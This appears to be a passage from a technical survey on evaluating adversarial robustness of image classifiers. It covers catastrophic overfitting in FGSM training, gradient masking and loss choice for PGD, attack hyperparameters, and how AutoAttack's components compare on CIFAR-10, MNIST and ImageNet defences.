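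Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to a particular filter. They also saw it with two-step PGD at larger budgets, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it with a different one-step attack. On ImageNet, however, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

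### Remedies, and the work of 2025 and 2026

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse in their CIFAR-10 tests but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue in *ZeroGrad* that tiny gradient entries play a key part in the collapse. They set these entries to zero before taking the step, because the sign function would otherwise move those pixel values as far as the ones that matter most.

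Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty such training methods with the same architecture and training schedule. On CIFAR-10 the best one-step methods reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 50.49% of PGD training with averaged weights, in less than half the time. Other methods were unstable. Over three runs, one of them, ELLE, averaged 50.74% under 10-step PGD, 47.19% under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation was 25 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that average and spread. If so, one network looked robust under PGD but had almost no robustness. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images, so a network that masks its gradients well enough to resist ten steps can be selected.

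A remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may also fail on other images. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the gradient step, on the medical image dataset PathMNIST, where it reached 74.86% clean accuracy and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Their own method, which adjusts the step size with the formula above, reached 84.88% and 35.54%. On a collapsed CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, they found that accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of about the length used in training, so the smaller attack did more damage.

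In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) asked why training does not restore the lost robustness. He saved the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. He then measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, although robustness fell by 69–77%, so the loss barely pushed gradient descent back toward the robust weights. His remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops. It prevented the collapse in all his runs, but it does not fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts as well.

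His measurements also show that PGD with only a few steps can overstate robustness, as FGSM can. Accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps broke the network. Three such steps can move the input at most 6/255 from the starting point, less than the budget of 8/255.

Researchers still disagree about what the collapsed network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a hidden pattern makes a network output a chosen label. This is close to the label-leaking explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. This loss coincides with the collapse but may not cause it.

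### How to read an FGSM column

High accuracy under FGSM is little evidence that a network is robust, though low accuracy does prove it is weak. The collapsed network above scored 86.7% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough to test a defence, and FGSM has almost no settings to adjust.

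Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy or rise with ε, but some FGSM results do one or the other. Accuracy above the clean figure suggests label leaking or a distorted loss. Accuracy that rises with ε shows that the attack overshoots at the larger budgets. An evaluator can partly correct these errors with little extra compute by running FGSM at several budgets up to ε and counting an image as broken if any run succeeds.

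*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that 20-step PGD is much stronger than FGSM on ordinary networks but only slightly stronger on adversarially trained ones, whose loss is closer to linear. We would therefore expect a small gap between the two attacks on a robust network. But a small gap alone is weak evidence of robustness, because masking that defeats both attacks would also produce one.

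Accuracy is sometimes lower under FGSM than under PGD with the same images and budget. Every FGSM image lies inside the region that PGD searches, so PGD has missed adversarial examples that a single step found. The steps may be too short or too few, as with ten steps of ε/10 from a random start on a linear classifier. PGD can also get stuck in a local minimum of the margin. Suppose the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2 as δ goes from 0 to 0.1, returns to 0.3 at δ = 0.2, and then declines steadily to −0.1 at δ = 1. PGD with steps of 0.04 from the original image goes back and forth around δ = 0.1, while FGSM with ε = 1 moves directly to δ = 1, where the image is misclassified.

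The worst-case accuracy in such a table is at most the FGSM figure, and usually lower, because the two attacks tend to fool the model on different images. The PGD results can't support any conclusion about the defence until the attack is rerun with more steps, a larger step size and several restarts.

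## Why PGD stalls when the loss gives it no usable gradient

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which is usually cross-entropy. On some networks the computed gradient is exactly zero or has the wrong sign, even though the networks are easy to fool. In these cases, taking more steps does not help, but using a different loss often does.

### The cross-entropy gradient

Written in logits, the cross-entropy loss is −z_y + ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)). Its gradient with respect to the image is:

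∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, where y is the correct class, z and p are the logits and probabilities, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. The first term pushes the correct class's logit down, and the others push the wrong classes' logits up. Because the wrong-class probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, the gradient equals Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), which is a sum of directions towards each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. As the network becomes more confident in the correct class, all the weights shrink towards zero.

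Tiny gradient entries matter only because computers store numbers with limited precision. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so with exact arithmetic an entry of 10⁻³⁰ would move a pixel value as far as an entry of 1.

### A confident network in 32-bit arithmetic

Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Suppose the correct class's logit is 20 higher than each of the nine others. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and together they have about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The correct class's probability should be about 1 − 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to 1. The computed value of 1 − p_y is therefore zero, and so is the first term of the gradient. The other terms survive because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero than near 1.

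Without the correct class's term, the rest of the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the correct class's logit at a rate of 3 and every wrong class's logit at a rate of 1. Brightening then narrows the correct class's lead, and the full gradient's entry for that pixel is positive, proportional to 3 − 1 = 2. Without the correct class's term, the entry is negative, proportional to −1, so PGD darkens the pixel and the lead grows.

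The computed value of 1 − p_y becomes inaccurate before it reaches zero. It is 13% too small when the logit for class y leads each of the other nine by 18, and it is zero from a lead of about 19.5.

At much larger leads, the wrong-class terms also vanish because their probabilities are too small for the number format to store. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, put this limit at a lead of 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. The 32-bit limit drops to about 87 on hardware that rounds the very smallest numbers to zero. Beyond the limit, the whole gradient is exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

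### Dividing the logits

Dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number does not change its predictions, so it cannot change the network's true robustness. If the division changes an attack's result, the attack was failing on at least one of the two versions, the original or the rescaled network.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* tested PGD on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a defence called neural level sets. It divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

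On the full test set, the network has 81.30% clean accuracy. PGD on the cross-entropy loss with unmodified logits, using five restarts of 100 steps each, reduced accuracy only to 78.94%. The same attack reduced it to 40.21% with a loss that provides a usable gradient.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give exact figures for another CIFAR-10 defence, at ε = 8/255:

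| Attack | Step size ε/10 | Step size ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by 1,000,000 | 12.9% | 2.5% |

FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling the logits. It uses the gradients of differences between logits, and Croce and Hein prove that multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change its output.

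In the unscaled rows, PGD gave the same accuracy at both step sizes, and on the neural level sets network it gave 78.94% at all three step sizes tested. An attack that cannot move gives the same result at every step size, so an evaluator could mistake it for one that has converged. Counting the zeros in the attack's gradient is an easy way to tell the difference.

Yu and Xu measured the logit leads of three CIFAR-10 defences. In two of them, the leads never exceeded 10, so the gradient could not vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. In the neural level sets network, most leads exceeded the limit above which it vanishes, and many were in the thousands. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic would not fix PGD there, but dividing the logits by 1,000 would reduce a lead of 10,000 to 10, which is small enough for the gradient not to vanish.

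### Multiplying the logits

Logits can also be too small to give PGD a usable gradient. Geometry-aware adversarial training gives more weight to training images that PGD breaks in few steps. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained such a network on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its logits by 10 during the attack. This lowered its accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 from 53.76% to 43.89%, whereas raising the number of steps to 200 without scaling the logits made little difference.

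The same multiplication weakened PGD on an ordinary adversarially trained network, where accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%, so no single scale suits every network. The ranking of the two defences also reversed. The geometry-aware network had looked seven points more robust than the ordinary one, but its lowest measured accuracy was 43.27%, against 46.08% for the ordinary one.

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores gradient flow. This seems inconsistent with the formula above, in which larger logits make the gradient smaller. More likely, multiplying helps by changing how the gradient weights the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 0.1 and those of eight other classes by 0.5. The runner-up then gets only 16% of the total weight in the gradient, and most of the rest goes to classes that are harder to reach. Multiplying the logits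 by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 87%.

An experiment by Yu and Xu fits this account better than their own explanation. They rescaled the logits before every PGD step to give the lead a chosen value, and the attack was strongest when that value was about 1. They attribute its weakness at smaller values to rounding errors. But when they repeated the test in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, accuracy varied with the lead in much the same way, apart from the point at which the gradient vanished. That is expected if the cause is the weighting of the classes, which does not depend on precision. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so if they were the cause, the weakness at small leads should have almost disappeared.

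### Margin losses: Carlini-Wagner and DLR

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss drops the exponentials:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient contains no probabilities that could shrink to zero. Its size does change with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could still cause trouble in principle. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which AutoAttack uses in one of its two PGD variants, removes that dependence by dividing by another difference of logits:

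DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the CW loss is −1.0 and the DLR loss is −1.0/1.9, or −0.53. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 changes the CW loss to −1,000 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.53, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero even in 64-bit arithmetic.

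*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the best fixed step size overall, PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. When each loss used its best setting for each network, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

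DLR has a weakness of its own. For a correctly classified image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is −(z_(2) − z_(3)) / (z_(1) − z_(3))². If the second and third logits are equal, this derivative is zero, so the attack stops lowering the correct class's logit and only pushes the two wrong classes' logits apart. This may partly explain why DLR needs careful tuning on some networks. On the neural level sets network, PGD with steps of ε/10 left 57.45% accuracy with DLR and 40.37% with CW, and DLR reached 44.62% only with steps of 2ε.

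Both losses also ignore most of the logits. Yu and Xu varied how many logits contributed to the gradient on one network and found that the attack grew stronger as more logits contributed.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps all the classes but replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the image's final-layer features and the weights for that class. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap between any two classes' scores cannot exceed 2, and over-confidence cannot make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. However, the attack ignores the lengths of the weight vectors and the constants the network adds to its logits, so it can rank the classes differently from the network it is attacking.

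### Rescaling by the margin

Yu and Xu's own remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss and all the logits but rescales them for each image at each step. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors"), is:

MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T·z / Δ), with T = 1

Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, so the rescaled gap is always 1, whether the original was 0.1 or 10,000. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

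Yu and Xu chose T = 1 by experiment, while *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a value. Let c = T/Δ be the factor that multiplies the logits. For a correctly classified image, the part of the gradient that closes the gap to the runner-up has size c(1 − p_y)·|∇(z_(2) − z_(1))|, where p_y is the probability of the correct class after rescaling. The number format fixes the largest possible rounding error, so the relative error is smallest when this part of the gradient is largest. Only the factor c(1 − p_y) depends on the scale. It is close to zero when c is very small, and also when c is very large, because 1 − p_y then shrinks exponentially. The best T lies between these extremes, where c(1 − p_y) peaks.

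The peak is at T = 1.28 with two classes and at T = 2.10 with ten classes when nine are tied for second place. Because the best value depends on all the logits, the new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes T before every step. The analysis also gives separate values for images the model already misclassifies and for targeted attacks.

Yu and colleagues tested the losses with the same 100-step PGD attack, and compared the results with published AutoAttack figures from at least 4,900 steps. The table gives robust accuracy on seven of their networks, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. Max-margin training, which appears twice, pushes the decision boundary away from the training images:

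| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.60% | 86.59% | 82.93% |
| MNIST, max-margin training | 95.09% | 95.33% | 95.59% | 94.91% | 94.80% | 91.40% |
| CIFAR-10, large adversarially trained network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
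| CIFAR-10, max-margin training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09% | 30.74% | 31.13% | 29.32% | 29.28% | 28.86% |
| CIFAR-100, progressive hardening | 26.18% | 26.69% | 27.26% | 25.24% | 25.16% | 24.57% |

On MNIST, changing the loss hardly helps PGD. CW and DLR were weaker than cross-entropy on all five networks, and T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by at most 0.29 points. AutoAttack still found up to 3.7 points more errors, so PGD's weakness there has another cause. On most CIFAR networks, rescaling lowered accuracy by one to four points and brought 100-step PGD close to AutoAttack.

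Using the theory to minimise rounding error exactly adds little. T-MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points stronger than MIFPE with T = 1, and it was slightly weaker on two ImageNet networks. This suggests that rounding error is not the main problem.

The max-margin network on CIFAR-10 is where every one of these losses fails. Even T-MIFPE left 7.3 points that AutoAttack removed.

### Imbalanced gradients

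The gradient of a margin loss is the difference of two gradients, and one of them can dominate and lead the attack in the wrong direction. Ma, Huang and colleagues call this problem imbalanced gradients (*Imbalanced Gradients*, 2020). It can occur even when the gradients are computed accurately and none is close to zero.

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by δ, between −2 and 2. The runner-up's logit is 1 − 0.9δ. The correct class's logit is 2 − δ for δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it stays at 2.5 below that range and at 1.5 above it. The margin loss, which is the runner-up's logit minus the correct class's, is −1 at δ = 0. Increasing δ from there lowers the correct logit slightly faster than the runner-up's, so the loss rises at a rate of 0.1 and PGD increases δ. It gets stuck around δ = 0.5, where the loss is −0.95 and the label is still correct. But at δ = −2, the runner-up's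 logit is 2.8 and the correct class's is 2.5, so the label is wrong. An attack that raised only the runner-up's logit would decrease δ from any starting point and succeed.

Ma and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. On four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, 20-step PGD caused more misclassifications when it raised only the highest wrong logit than when it used the full margin loss. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, the full margin loss caused more.

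Their margin decomposition attack uses its first 20 steps on one of the margin's two terms, switching terms between restarts, and the remaining 80 on the full margin. They ran it on 17 adversarially trained defences at 8/255. On six of them, including max-margin training, it left accuracy more than two points lower than the best of four other single attacks did. Accuracy for adversarial interpolation training was 73.05% under PGD with cross-entropy, 73.12% under CW, 52.87% under DLR and 45.07% under margin decomposition. So the CW loss, which solves the vanishing gradient on the neural level sets network, did not help here.

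One cause is label smoothing, which trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspect that this flattens the wrong classes' logits, so that their gradients become small beside the correct class's. They tested the idea by training the same architecture with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
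| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

A developer who used only PGD would credit label smoothing with a gain of 5.8 points on the adversarially trained network, but that gain disappears under the stronger attack.

Ma and colleagues also measure the imbalance directly, as the ratio of the total gradient on the pixel values where one term dominates to the total where the other does. The ratio can help identify networks whose robustness PGD may overestimate, but it does not predict the size of the overestimate. One defence had a higher ratio than two others that proved 11 and 34 points less robust.

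Targeted attacks are a simpler alternative to margin decomposition. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class at a time and keeps the best result over all of them, so it need not follow whichever wrong class currently scores highest. On the adversarial interpolation network, the targeted DLR loss left 37.53% accuracy, compared with 45.07% for untargeted margin decomposition and 37.54% for a targeted version of it. Targeting takes about ten times as many steps on a ten-class problem. Ma and colleagues report that an ensemble with their attacks beats AutoAttack on most defences, but by no more than 0.4 points.

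### Starting with cross-entropy and finishing with DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), try to get the strength of a targeted attack at the cost of an untargeted one. Their hybrid uses cross-entropy in the short initialisation phase of Auto-PGD, the PGD variant with automatic step sizes, and DLR in all the steps after it. An extended version adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class. The table shows the results at 8/255 on three robust networks of the same architecture:

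| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR, extended | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

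On CIFAR-10, the extended hybrid took 275 seconds and the targeted attack took 1,938, and their results differed by 0.15 points. Reversing the order of the losses made the hybrid weaker than DLR alone on all three datasets.

The tests cover only networks already robust to strong attacks, so they do not show how the hybrid behaves when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. It would probably lose little, because it switches to DLR after the first phase. Imbalanced gradients could be a bigger problem, since untargeted DLR overestimated the robust accuracy of the adversarial interpolation network by about 15 points.

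No choice of loss helps PGD when the network itself is discontinuous, because its logits jump as the image changes. One CIFAR-10 defence of this kind, which passes on only the largest activations in each layer, was originally reported to keep 52.4% accuracy under attack. In the AutoAttack paper's tests, Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 32.38% with cross-entropy, 32.09% with CW and 31.27% with DLR. The gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when given more queries and ten restarts.

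## How attack strength is chosen: budget, steps, step size and restarts

Besides the loss, an evaluator has to choose the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts. Evaluators mostly choose the budget by convention. The best values for the other settings depend on the network under attack, so settings that work well on one network can make another look robust.

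### Where the customary budgets came from

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their networks at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They did not derive either number, but later work kept both. Carlini and colleagues give a rough reason why the two datasets need different budgets. People can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, well below that level.

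The MNIST budget is also close to the largest at which ordinary adversarial training works. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the same network failed at every budget above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) puts the limit near 0.35 and tries to exceed it by continuing from a network already trained at a smaller budget. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network, trained at 0.3, drops sharply just beyond that budget. AutoAttack left this network with 88.50% accuracy at ε = 0.3. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked it at ε = 0.33, a budget one tenth larger, and left 49.1% accuracy on 1,000 images, about 39 points lower.

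The usual budget on ImageNet has shrunk. Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets up to 16/255, and three of the ImageNet defences collected in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) were also meant for 16/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the current standard, 4/255, for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. A smaller budget makes sense for larger images because they have more values to change. In a linear model, FGSM at 4/255 on a 224×224 colour image still shifts the output about 25 times as far as FGSM at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image.

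RobustBench also fixes an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Its developers took all these thresholds from earlier papers, on the understanding that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. The ℓ2 test is milder than the ℓ∞ test, since a change of 8 levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Two adversarially trained networks from one group, one trained for each norm, kept 49.25% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 69.24% at ℓ2 0.5.

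### The case against 8/255, and for a fixed standard

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because its changes are easy to detect. They attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and trained a simple classifier to recognise attacked images from their frequency content. AutoAttack, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all fooled the network every time. The classifier missed none of the AutoAttack images, compared with 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini-Wagner images. Detection improved with resolution. On ImageNet pictures, the classifier missed 11% of AutoAttack images when the pictures were shrunk to 32 pixels a side and 4% at 64 pixels.

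The comparison favours DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Dong and colleagues measured a median change of 0.003 for DeepFool, less than one intensity level. AutoAttack changed pixels by up to eight levels, when one would usually have been enough. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test at smaller budgets and still judged AutoAttack's changes too strong. But none of their attacks tried to evade the detector, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The experiment shows that full-budget attacks leave detectable traces when the attacker doesn't try to hide them, but not that 8/255 is the wrong budget for measuring a classifier's worst case.

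The better argument for the standard budgets is practical. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor the RobustBench team claims that these budgets describe real attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect a network that fails against small ℓp changes to fail against realistic attacks too, though one that withstands small changes may still fail against them. A fixed ε also makes results from different papers comparable and stops developers from choosing the budget at which their defence looks best. However, developers then tune their defences to that one number, as the sudden drop on MNIST suggests.

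### Step size and step count

PGD can move a pixel value by at most the number of steps times the step size. After a random start, a value may have to cross the whole range the budget allows, which is 2ε wide. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 levels, so a value could move at most 14 levels in a range 16 levels wide. If the worst case puts every value at one end of its range, about an eighth of the values start too far away to get there. Their 20-step test attack can move a value up to 40 levels.

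*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* sets the number of steps to 2.5ε/α, so the steps can total 2.5ε, 25% more than the full 2ε width of the allowed range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, that is ten steps. Durgule's attack takes 20 steps of 0.25ε, which can total 5ε, twice as much.

Steps can also be too long. Take the one-pixel margin from the discussion of FGSM, g(δ) = 0.5 − 4δ + 4δ², with δ between −1 and 1. The label is wrong wherever g is negative, which is between about 0.15 and 0.85. Ten steps from the original image give:

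| Step size | Lowest margin on the way | Margin after the tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With steps of 0.01, the attack stops short of the errors. With steps of 1, it jumps between δ = 0 and δ = 1 and passes over them. With steps of 0.75, it lands on an error at every odd step and leaves it at every even step, so an implementation that returns only the final point would report failure after an even number of steps. In general, a step of 2ε or more moves every value to an edge of its range, so plain PGD visits only corners of the region and cannot find an error in the interior.

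Published advice on step size conflicts because the best step size depends on the number of steps. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested ten-step PGD on tabular network-security data with five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10. The attack grew stronger as the step size increased, and matched FGSM only at 0.05 and above. *ME-Net* (2019), with 100 steps on CIFAR-10, found that smaller steps made the attack stronger. A hundred steps of 2/255 can cross the allowed region a dozen times, so the attack can already reach any part of it and benefits from a finer search. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. That is too small for any attack with a random start, and the same setting helped the diverse ensemble look robust in its original evaluation.

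*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random, which removes the need to choose one. It reports better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same amount of computation. Attacks that adjust their own step size are more common today.

### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduces Auto-PGD. The paper first tests PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to flatten below the level that Auto-PGD reached.

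Each Auto-PGD step has two parts:

z = Π( x_t + η · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + 0.75·(z − x_t) + 0.25·(x_t − x_{t−1}) )

The point z is where ordinary PGD would go with step size η. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move as momentum. It starts with η = 2ε, so the first step, which has no momentum, takes every value to an edge of its allowed range.

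The attack then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a 100-step run these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- It did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and it has found no higher loss since then.

The second condition detects cycles. An attack that repeatedly makes four small gains and then loses them all in one step raises the loss on 80% of its steps, so it passes the first test without making progress. After each halving, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and searches around it with the shorter step. A run that halves the step size at all eight checkpoints ends with a step of ε/128.

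Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy on the 43 networks already used to compare losses to 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the DLR loss, 0.8 and 1.9 points lower than the best fixed-step PGD. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on those.

The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 200-step run differ from those of a 100-step run. The 200-step run explores for longer, and its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. To check whether 100 steps were enough, an evaluator has to rerun the attack from the start.

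### What the four parts of AutoAttack add

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the previous ones. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gets one run of 100 steps. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss gets 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes, and so does the targeted version of FAB. Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, gets 5,000 queries. The table shows the accuracy each attack leaves on its own:

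| Network and budget | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 8/255 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets, 0.031 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, largest activations only, 0.031 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
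| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, 0.3 | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

On an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, combining the attacks gains only a fraction of a point over the best single attack. The combination is mainly useful when one attack fails. Against the network that keeps only its largest activations, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, so it fooled no images. Across all the deterministic networks tested, the largest shortfall against the best attack was 89 points for cross-entropy Auto-PGD, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for targeted DLR. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks, which suggests that gradients are a poor guide on MNIST even when they do not vanish.

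AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, by more than ten points in 13 cases. On the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

Square Attack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues gave it 30 restarts instead of one on the network that keeps only its largest activations, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached.

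### Restarts, targeted runs and worst-case scoring

An evaluator who runs several attacks on a deterministic classifier should count an image as correct only if every run fails on it. Each added run can therefore only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. This rule is fair to the defender because a real attacker can also try several perturbations, check the predicted labels and use whichever one works. If the classifier's outputs are random, an attack may succeed by luck, so the rule needs more care.

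Attacks have to be scored image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, with ten in common. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, so a paper that reports the lower of the two averages would report 60%. Counting every image that either attack fools leaves 30%.

More restarts usually strengthen an attack slightly. In *ME-Net*'s tests of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, 100-step PGD with steps of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 43.8% with ten restarts, 43.3% with 20 and 41.9% with 50. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starts, but going from ten to 50 lowered accuracy by almost two more points in these tests.

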